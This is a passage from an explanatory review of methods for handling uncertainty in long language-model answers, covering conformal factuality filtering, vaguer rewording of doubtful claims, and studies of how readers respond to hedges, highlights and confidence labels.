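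The assistant also has to decide how much to withhold. The decision rule based its thresholds on the value of each outcome and needed well-calibrated confidence. A developer can instead choose an acceptable error rate and use answers that people have already checked to find the matching confidence cutoff. This method doesn't require calibrated confidence scores.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted a statistical technique called conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Their method deletes claims as follows:

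1. **Check some answers.** The developer collects answers to questions like those users will ask, splits them into claims, scores each claim and has people mark it true or false.
2. **Find a cutoff for each answer.** This is the lowest cutoff above which every claim is true. It equals the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if the answer has no errors.
3. **Choose one cutoff.** With *n* checked answers and an error allowance of α, the developer sorts the cutoffs from low to high and takes number *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
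4. **Filter new answers.** A program keeps only the claims that score above the chosen cutoff, and a language model joins them into prose.

The highest-scoring false claim about the botanist is her birth year, so the cutoff for that answer is 0.60. The five claims with higher scores are true. But the developer can only learn this by checking the claims, which isn't possible for every new answer.

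Suppose the developer has checked nine other answers, and their cutoffs are 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. With an error allowance of 20%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest cutoff is 0.75. The botanist answer becomes "She was a botanist, born in Scotland, who studied mosses and published a flora." This removes both errors, but also the true claims about Edinburgh and Darwin.

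### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the nine checked ones, so that the ten answers were equally likely to arrive in any order. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. The proof also assumes that no two cutoffs are equal, which a developer can ensure by adding a tiny random number to each score.

The new answer also has a cutoff, which the developer doesn't know. Because the ten cutoffs are exchangeable, this one is equally likely to take any of the ten places when they are sorted.

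If the new answer's hidden cutoff is among the eight lowest of the ten, at most seven of the checked cutoffs are below it, so the eighth smallest checked cutoff is above it. The filter is then strict enough to remove every false claim. This happens eight times in ten. If the hidden cutoff is ninth or tenth, the filter is too lenient and keeps at least one false claim. The botanist answer's cutoff of 0.60 would be seventh of the ten, so the filter removes all of that answer's false claims.

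For any *n* and α that give a *k* no larger than *n*,

P(the filtered answer has no false claims) = *k* ÷ (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds at most 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) to the probability. If *k* is larger than *n*, no checked cutoff is strict enough and the filter has to delete everything. Nine answers are enough for an allowance of 10%, but an allowance of 5% takes at least nineteen.

Under the guarantee, at least 80% of filtered answers should contain no errors, which is much stricter than requiring 80% of claims to be true. A cutoff of 0.75 also doesn't mean that each remaining claim has a 75% chance of being true.

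The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, but with random scores the filter would have to delete nearly everything to meet it.

### What filtering removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets and personally checked the claims. They scored each claim mainly by counting how many of five new answers supported it.

| Questions | Answers without errors, before | After | Claims removed |
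|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
| Google searches | About 78% | About 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

The biographies show that meeting the guarantee can mean removing a lot of detail when most answers initially contain an error. For example, a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his birth date and award nominations but kept his newspaper, books and teaching.

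The developer could keep more claims by setting a weaker target, such as requiring only that 70% of the remaining claims be true in most answers. The same proof applies, but Mohri and Hashimoto tried this and found the gains small.

### Limits of the guarantee

The 80% is an average over questions. If half the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones, filtered answers could be free of errors 95% of the time for the first group and only 65% for the second. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that, with a single cutoff, the guarantee failed more often in GPT-3.5 Turbo's short biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had few views. Readers should therefore trust the average least for subjects such as a little-known botanist.

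The 80% success rate is also an average over possible sets of checked answers. A developer normally checks one set and keeps using the cutoff it gives. That cutoff's true success rate varies around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points if the set has nine answers and about 4 points if it has 100.

The new questions and answers also have to resemble the checked ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from small open models. The share of answers without errors could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the checked answers brought the share back to the target, but the filter then removed every claim from many more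 answers.

An empty answer has no false claims, so it counts as a success. A filter that deleted every claim in four out of five answers would meet the 80% target even if all the others contained false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, and how many still had enough correct information to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter often left little useful information, even though the models had been given a reference text containing the information they needed.

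Errors that the model always repeats make this much worse. If a false claim appears in every fresh answer, its score is 1.00, and no claim can score higher. If two of the nine checked answers contain such an error, the eighth smallest cutoff is 1.00, and the filter removes every claim from every new answer. The developer then has to accept more errors or find a score that doesn't depend on repetition.

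### Keeping more of the answer

Cherian and colleagues let the method's cutoff vary with features of the question, such as how well known the subject is, so that the guarantee holds within each group of questions. The filter then keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about rare ones. They also trained a weighted combination of four confidence scores to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

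Even 39% is a small part of a medical answer, so the third change lets the target probability of having no errors vary. The system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability that the result has no errors. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% target meant deleting nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and were well calibrated.

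Reporting 63% is honest, but a single score for the whole answer doesn't show the reader where an error might be. The system also scores individual claims, which could help the reader find errors, but it uses those scores only to decide what to delete.

Other work changes how the filter handles differences between questions or links between claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the claim scores for each question before applying one cutoff to all of them. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true, which matters when one step of an argument depends on another. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours whole answers whose claims score well instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports that this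 gives more useful answers than deletion, particularly when claims depend heavily on each other.

### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

Deletion is the extreme case of being vague, since an assistant that says nothing about the birth year rules out no year at all. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method for stopping somewhere in between. Suppose the model answers "When was the botanist born?" 100 times, giving 1841 in 60 answers, 1843 in 10, 1847 in 20 and 1862 in 10. The method then works like this:

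1. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing and starts with the largest group, 1841.
2. It adds the groups closest in meaning, even if a more distant one is larger. It would add 1843 before 1847.
3. It stops when the groups cover a target share of the answers. For a target of 80%, it needs 1841, 1843 and 1847, which cover 90%.
4. It writes a claim that fits the included answers and excludes the others, such as "She was born in the 1840s."
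5. The developer uses questions with known answers to choose the target share.

The last step uses Learn-Then-Test, which statistically tests each possible share and accepts those whose error rate is convincingly below the allowance. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof requires a cutoff beyond which stricter filtering is always safe. A language model's rewrites don't guarantee this, because a rewrite meant to be vaguer can add something new. Learn-Then-Test doesn't require such a cutoff, and its guarantee holds with high probability for the particular set of checked questions, not just on average over many sets.

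Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to answer the questions and GPT-4o to rewrite the claims. On SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions from Google searches, accuracy rose as the answers became vaguer and stayed within the guaranteed range. But the error allowances on SimpleQA ran from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest permitted more wrong answers than right ones.

They also report that their small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which scores 38.2% on SimpleQA. But they changed the grading to accept vaguer answers, so the comparison isn't between equally specific answers. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv. At the vaguest setting shown, its answer became "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which would be of little use to someone who needed the city.

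One baseline prompted Llama to make its own claims less specific until they reached a given level of confidence. Llama tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of the level. Its claims were too vague when the target confidence was low and too specific when the target was high.

They then trained Llama on 3,770 of the rewritten claims and tested it on claims from biographies. The trained versions followed the requested confidence level better than the prompted version did. They left the founding date of the United States unchanged and shortened one man's birth date from May 8, 1994 to just the year. At a higher confidence level, the birth date became "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". This is worse than deleting the date, because the phrase gives the reader no useful information and doesn't follow from the original date.

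### Selective Abstraction

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, applied the same idea to whole long answers. In their method, Selective Abstraction, the model splits its answer into claims and rates each from 0 to 100. If a claim falls below a threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does, and then rewrites the answer.

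With invented ratings for the vaguer versions and a threshold of 0.75, the doubtful claims about the botanist would change like this:

| Original claim | Vaguer versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taught in Edinburgh (0.70) | Taught in Scotland (0.80) | Taught in Scotland |
| Born in 1841 (0.60) | Born in the 1840s (0.80) | Born in the 1840s |
| Wrote to Darwin (0.45) | Wrote to other scientists (0.85) | Wrote to other scientists |
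| Won a medal in 1889 (0.30) | Won a medal (0.40); received an award (0.50) | Omitted |

The new answer makes seven claims, all true, while deletion at the same threshold left four. But the conformal guarantee for deletion doesn't apply to these rewrites, so the developer would have to recalibrate the threshold.

Goren and colleagues measure how much information a claim carries by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

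information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of things of that kind).

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. From these counts, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Changing London to England therefore loses a bit over a quarter of the information, while deleting the birthplace loses all of it. Rare details score higher whether or not the reader wants them. Wikidata's coverage is also patchy. When a person estimated scores for 100 claims, only half of the estimates were within 0.05 of the measure's scores.

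The tests covered five models, 183 biographies and 76 questions on other topics. An automated checker compared claims with Wikipedia. For each method, Goren and colleagues plotted the share of claims that were false against the share of information kept, and summarized the curve by the area under it. Compared with deletion, Selective Abstraction reduced that area by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions.

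They also compared it with simpler methods that retained the same amount of information. The table shows how much higher each alternative's error rate was, averaged over the five models.

| Alternative | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty | 12.0 points | 9.6 points |
| Have it remove or soften doubtful parts of its answer | 11.2 points | 4.5 points |
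| Repeat that revision four times | 19.5 points | 18.5 points |
| Merge five answers into one | 16.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Have it check its answer with further questions | 15.6 points | 20.6 points |

Setting a confidence threshold in the prompt didn't help, since asking for 10%, 50% or 90% confidence gave similar results. The strongest alternative had the model revise each low-rated claim separately, without writing a series of vaguer versions. Selective Abstraction improved on it by only 7% to 8% on average, so most of its advantage over the simple prompts probably comes from handling each claim separately.

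The developer can choose the threshold with a version of the conformal method that limits the share of false claims instead of the share of answers with any error. In repeated tests, the error rate was usually close to the target. But the proof assumes that individual claims are exchangeable, and claims from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, so a hundred claims from three biographies are much weaker evidence than a hundred from separate biographies.

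### When vagueness goes too far

The method can fail by leaving in false claims or by removing too much information. Both happened with a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. About 70% of the original claims were false. At a threshold of 75, 38% of the claims were false, including Cukor's date of death, which was given as August 11, 1993, a decade too late. The method left the date alone because the model's confidence in it was high. At 98, the answer included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Only 17% of its claims were false, but it kept just 18% of the original information.

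Goren and colleagues tested whether the edited answers were more useful than the originals. GPT-5.6 Sol compared 100 pairs three times in a blind test. The majority verdict favored the edited answer in 58 pairs, the original in 21 and neither in 21. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

The results depended heavily on the model. For gpt-oss-120b, the edited answer won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. For GPT-5.2, the most accurate model in the test, the edited answer won 3 and lost 12. In many of those losses, both answers were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Making claims less specific worked better than deleting them for GPT-5.2 too, but leaving the answer alone was often better than either. Current models are probably closer to GPT-5.2 than to the small open models, so an assistant built on one should edit fewer claims,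 and only those with a high chance of error.

The method is also slow. Even with the rewriting done in parallel, gpt-oss-120b took 281 seconds per biography instead of 109. Asking it to reason for longer took 231 seconds and barely changed the error rate.

### Whether to tell the reader

A vaguer claim has an advantage over a hedged one because nobody can drop the uncertainty when copying it. But the reader may not recognize "born in the 1840s" as a sign of doubt, because writers often give a decade when the exact year doesn't matter. If the assistant leaves a claim out entirely, the reader can't tell which facts it was unsure of.

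Most of these systems don't mention what they have removed. Mohri and Hashimoto's instructions for joining biographical claims tell the model to say that it doesn't know enough only if no claims remain. In one example, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. A user looking for the football player of the same name wouldn't know that the original answer had mentioned him.

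Their mathematics example happens to make the omission visible. GPT-4 had to add three powers of *i* and got one wrong. The filter deleted that step, leaving the sum as *i* + *i*⁻²⁵ + *i*. Readers can see that *i*⁻²⁵ still needs to be simplified, whereas nothing in a biography shows that a birth year has been removed.

An answer reads more smoothly when the assistant doesn't mention what it left out, and a reader who only wants to know what the botanist studied doesn't need a list of omissions. OpenAI's rule on omitting unnecessary uncertain details makes sense for such cases. At strict cutoffs, a full list could also be longer than the answer.

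Readers may draw false conclusions from what an answer leaves out. The answer about shingles said that the vaccine is given in two doses and that people should have it once in their lifetime. If a filter deleted only the claims about the two doses, a reader could easily conclude that one injection is enough. The answer would still pass, because the filter checks the remaining claims and not what readers infer from them. Similarly, someone who asks which medicines interact with a drug will probably assume that a medicine missing from the list is safe.

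The decision rule gave every omitted claim a value of zero. That is reasonable for the botanist's medal if nobody asked about it, but an omission that misleads the reader should count as a loss. Hedging would then be better than omission at some confidence levels where the rule calls for omission.

When the assistant tells the reader it has left something out, it should name only the topic. "I left out some details" has the same fault as a general disclaimer, and "I left out a medal she may have won in 1889" is a hedged claim that still suggests the false medal to the reader. Goren and colleagues recommend being open about vaguer wording in high-stakes settings, but they tested only undisclosed edits, so their results don't show whether readers would find a stated gap more useful.

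A sensible default would be to mention a gap when the user asked for the missing detail, would expect it, or might act differently because it isn't there. For a curator writing a label, the botanist answer could read, "She was a botanist, born in Scotland in the 1840s, who studied mosses and published a flora. She taught in Scotland and wrote to other scientists. I'm not sure of her exact birth year or whether she received any awards." The last sentence gives the curator two things to look up without suggesting a wrong year or a wrong award.

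## How readers respond to the markers

Researchers who test uncertainty markers on readers measure four outcomes. *Trust* is how reliable readers say the answer or the assistant is. *Agreement* is how often they end up giving the assistant's answer as their own. *Checking* is how often they look for other evidence, such as by opening a source or searching the web. *Accuracy* is how often their final decision is correct. A marker can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a curator who reads "I think she was born in 1841" might trust the assistant less and still print 1841 on the label.

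Lower trust isn't an improvement if most of the claims are true. Readers' agreement with the assistant is informative only when researchers count it separately for right and wrong answers. If a hedge makes readers reject a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, they have become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Readers show *appropriate reliance* when they accept claims that are right and reject or check claims that are wrong.

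### Hedges in words

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about little-known capital cities, along with the opening words of Marvin's answer but not the answer itself. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the city later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, such as "I'm certain it's", or plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They therefore treated a claim without a hedge as about as certain as one that began with "I'm certain".

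Participants had only the wording to go on, so the game isolates the effect of wording well. It probably overstates the effect of a hedge in a long answer, where the reader also sees the claim and the detail around it. Choosing to look something up also took no effort in the game, whereas a curator might need a morning in the archive.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people learn how far to trust an assistant's hedges. In three more versions of the game, 25 new people each played 50 rounds and got feedback on every choice. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

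| Marvin's wording | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Confident when right and hedged when wrong, throughout | 97% over all rounds |
| Five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% in those rounds, 86% afterwards |
| Five hedged right answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% in those rounds, 98% afterwards |

Players recovered fully from needless hedges but not from confident errors, even though Marvin's wording was perfect in the last 30 rounds of both versions. The confident errors also made players slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude careless ones, which may have raised all of these scores.

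For the players who met confident errors, about two-thirds of Marvin's confident answers in the first 20 rounds were right, so a player who couldn't tell which were wrong would still have gained points by relying on all of them. Zhou and colleagues describe these players as relying on Marvin too much, but the players were responding sensibly to bad markers.

People respond to hedges differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar task to bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. They relied on confident wording 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 90% in the earlier game, so the rate seems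 to depend a lot on the people and phrases in the test.

Hedges also had less effect in Japanese, where the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary speech, which may make each hedge less informative. GPT-4o does too, and when Rathi and colleagues prompted it to express its certainty in Japanese, most of its markers were weak ones such as "I think". If a developer translates an assistant's English hedges into Japanese word for word, the assistant could therefore hedge often but warn readers less than it does in English.

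The grammatical subject of a hedge can also affect how readers respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective. This may be because the first phrase means the assistant might be mistaken, whereas the second could mean that experts disagree and the assistant is reporting their disagreement correctly. The result fits OpenAI's preference for phrases like "I think" and "I'm not sure".

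### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants saw each answer with a short explanation but not the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities.

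When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence did. Some of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants had no reason to expect such a hard set.

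In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. Each version opened with the wording that expressed confidence. When that wording matched the model's actual confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is some of the best evidence that verbal hedges can convey a model's information about its own reliability. However, the experiment tested readers' beliefs about single answers, not what they would do with a page of claims.

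Longer explanations also made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Length therefore acts as an unintended marker of certainty. If an assistant hedges its claim about the botanist's medal and then adds two sentences about the award ceremony, the added detail could weaken the hedge.

### Marking words and reasoning steps

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show readers where in an answer the uncertainty lies. They recruited 192 people with experience of language models, nearly all with a degree and none with a medical job, and gave each of them eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o mini had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google before giving their own answer. The researchers split them into four groups of 48:

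- One group saw the answer with no marks.
- One saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- One saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- One saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded.

| Outcome | No marks | One score | Scored arguments | Shaded words |
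|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: confidence in the AI, out of 5 | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Checking: web searches per question | 0.34 | No significant change | 0.25 | No significant change |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading words, which should warn readers, instead raised their agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Readers therefore got no better at choosing which answers to accept. Elsewhere, the paper reports an 11-point rise for wrong answers. None of the marks significantly changed how much people trusted the AI or how often their final answers were correct.

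The group with scored arguments searched less, and their link clicks fell from 0.56 per question to 0.32. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these readers relied on the diagram instead of checking, and consider this a risk. However, the scored arguments may have spared people unnecessary searches on right answers without reducing their searches on wrong ones. The group made 0.16 searches per question when the AI was right and 0.34 when it was wrong. Readers with no marks also averaged 0.34, and how much they checked didn't depend significantly on whether the AI was right. Even so, the scored-argument group's final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because the questions were too hard for a quick search to settle.

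The experiment can't show that finer marks are worse in general, because the three displays also differed in where their scores came from. The shading used token probabilities, which are a weak guide to factual errors, while the other scores came from asking the model. The researchers also didn't select the scores for quality, because they wanted to test what current systems would show. Readers would have been right to ignore poor marks. Afterwards, some people called the shading a guide to what needed checking, and others called it "visual noise".

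Highlighting worked better in earlier research cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), where programmers finished faster when a system highlighted the parts of its code that they were likely to edit. Knowing what they will need to change is more useful to programmers than knowing how uncertain the model is about each word. The review also describes an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

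### Markers in longer texts

Few of these experiments resemble reading a long answer. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *U-Lens*. They first watched 12 people read biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations written by a small open model, and asked them to highlight anything doubtful while thinking aloud. The readers marked single words, whole sentences and longer passages, as well as places where two statements didn't fit together. One reader questioned a text that described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. A hedge on either date wouldn't capture this doubt, because it is about the two claims together.

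The readers in this study were suspicious of both very specific and vague details, and they also relied on what they already knew. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to doubt the whole text instead of particular claims. Readers in that position most need markers that show which claims to check.

Mei and colleagues then built a system, U-Lens, that groups the doubtful parts of an answer into items to inspect and ranks them by priority. For each item, it gives information for judging the doubt and suggests what to do. Eighteen people used both U-Lens and a simpler display of confidence cues to check long answers on a limited budget. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, focused on better targets and found the work less demanding. This suggests that an ordered list of things to check can be more useful than the same doubts scattered through the text. Because the study compared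 two kinds of marker, it doesn't show how either compares with an unmarked answer.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested marks that show whether evidence supports each claim, rather than how confident the model is. The system splits an answer about scientific papers into claims, matches each one to passages in the papers, and flags the claims it can't match. It also lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one and a version with ordinary source citations for the other.

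PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but it didn't significantly change how much of the model's text they kept. The researchers measured reliance as one minus the share of words changed, and it averaged 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people under time pressure may keep text they no longer trust because rewriting it is hard work.

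That conclusion is plausible, but the measure of reliance is not precise enough to establish it. Correcting one wrong year in a 300-word draft would lower the score by less than 0.01. An editor who fixed only the factual errors would appear to rely on the draft almost completely, and one who rewrote it in a different style but kept all the errors would appear independent. To learn whether the marks helped, the researchers would have had to count the errors left in the finished texts.

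### Labels and percentages

Warren and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. Some saw no indicator, while others saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble stating the confidence, or icons for the chatbot's sources, with or without a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

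The indicators made little difference. People who saw any of the high-confidence versions rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and people who saw the low-confidence versions rated it at 3.62, still well above the middle of the scale. After the researchers told everyone whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no significant effect on trust, but trust differed greatly between right and wrong answers.

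A confidence marker is a substitute for knowing whether a claim is true, so readers who learn the truth no longer need it. That the effect disappeared at that point doesn't mean markers are useless. The small effect beforehand is more worrying, since that is when a reader has to decide. The experiment also couldn't show whether good markers help people separate right answers from wrong ones, because wrong answers were as likely to carry high confidence as right ones. And it measured only opinions, since nobody had to check the drug dose or act on it.

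People who had seen high confidence did lose more trust on average, once they learned the truth, than people who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers might therefore prefer cautious indicators. This fits the results of the trivia game, where confident errors did lasting damage.

Interviews with eight AI users also showed that people interpret percentages differently. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had double-checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. Several people switched between meanings within one interview. A single score for the whole botanist answer has the same ambiguity, and attaching the number to one claim removes most of it.

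In a survey of 1,000 AI users by the same team, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They were more likely to search online or look at its sources. Many people apparently want to know how confident a chatbot is but don't ask, which is a reason for an assistant to mark uncertainty without being asked.

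### Hedges in the wrong place

The clearest evidence that placement matters comes from a puzzle task, not from reading long answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of a person directing an AI system to place pieces in a pattern. The person knew the target pattern but couldn't see the pieces, so an instruction such as "the pink piece" could fit several, and the AI often picked the wrong one without saying so. The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in five groups. For each of the AI's moves, participants judged how likely it was to be right and said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. About 36% of the moves were right.

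| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| The description, with hedges chosen by the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
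| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. An exact description helped a lot because they knew which piece the person had asked for and could compare it with the description. Someone who asks when the botanist was born can't compare "1841" with a date they already know, so describing a factual claim more exactly would usually help less.

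For the third group, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants' acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, and they told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board. No real assistant could hedge this accurately, since it would have to know which of its moves were wrong, so the result shows the most that hedging can help.

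For the fourth group, the researchers used the same wording but placed it according to the AI's own uncertainty. This rule hedged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. The second comparison rests on few moves, but the hedges appear to have put people off right moves at least as much as wrong ones.

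The hedged moves were wrong 69% of the time, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have been nearly as accurate. In this set of moves, the AI's stated uncertainty had a discrimination of 0.5, the same as guessing. The hedges easily pass the decision rule's test of more than one false claim in five, but random hedges would too, so passing doesn't show that the hedges are on the right moves. To judge a set of hedges, a developer needs to compare the error rate among hedged claims with the error rate among the rest.

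This also helps to explain why hedges based on the model's confidence worked for Steyvers and colleagues but not for Poelitz and colleagues. In the first study, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers could, while in the second it carried almost no information about which moves were wrong. The hedges made the AI seem less confident by a similar amount in both hedged puzzle groups, so participants had understood them, and better phrasing wouldn't have helped.

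### Effects on unmarked claims

When an assistant hedges one claim, the reader may become more confident in the claims it didn't hedge. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this effect with news headlines. They showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false, and asked how accurate each one was. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. The second group rated the tagged headlines somewhat less accurate than the first group did, and the untagged ones somewhat more accurate. Six of the untagged headlines were false, so the warnings had made some false news more believable.

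A reader doesn't have to be careless for this to happen. Pennycook and colleagues show that it follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, if the reader thinks that someone may have checked the untagged items. The same reasoning applies to claims in an answer. Let *h* be the share of false claims that the assistant marks and *f* the share of true claims that it marks. Then

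odds that an unmarked claim is true = odds that any claim is true × (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *h*).

The odds that an unmarked claim is true go up whenever the assistant marks false claims more often than true ones (*h* > *f*), so readers *should* then trust unmarked claims somewhat more. Hedges based on the SpanUQ probe would mark 55% of the false claims and 12% of the true ones, which would raise the chance that an unmarked claim is true from 81% to 90%.

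Markers do harm when they raise readers' trust in the unmarked claims by more than is justified. If the assistant's hedges were random, *h* would equal *f*, and the unmarked claims would be as reliable as before. But readers can't see *h* or *f*, and a random hedge looks the same as a well-placed one. Errors that a model repeats consistently are especially dangerous, because an assistant that hedges by counting support would leave them unmarked, and its careful hedges elsewhere would make them look safer.

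The puzzle experiment tested this with an AI system, with mixed results. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, participants accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge. Participants who saw the same descriptions without any hedges accepted 56% of those moves. An implied truth effect would raise acceptance in this way, but the difference wasn't significant. With perfectly targeted hedges, acceptance of the unhedged wrong moves instead fell from 51% to 37%. Seeing the AI admit doubt about some moves may have made those participants more suspicious of all of them.

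The shaded words in the medical experiment may have had a similar effect. If readers took unshaded words as reliable, a mostly unshaded answer could look more trustworthy than one with no shading, which would explain why agreement rose. But Villavicencio and colleagues measured agreement with whole answers, so they couldn't separate the effect on shaded parts from that on the rest.

Readers' trust in an assistant's unmarked claims may also have less room to rise than their trust in headlines. People in the trivia game relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time before Marvin had given them any feedback. If readers already treat an unmarked claim as certain, a hedge elsewhere can't raise their trust in it much. The increase would then be larger among sceptical readers, such as people who have learned that chatbots make mistakes and look for signs of which claims to believe.

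In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Marking some false headlines "FALSE" made people more willing to share the unmarked ones. When the researchers also marked some true headlines "TRUE", this side effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. People could now see that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

An assistant with web search could do something similar by saying which claims it has looked up. It might write, "A library catalogue lists her flora of Scottish mosses. I think she was born in 1841, and she taught in Edinburgh." The curator would then have less reason to assume the assistant had confirmed the job in Edinburgh. This makes the answer longer, and it would badly mislead the curator if the assistant hadn't consulted the catalogue.

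## Scoring the markers in a long answer

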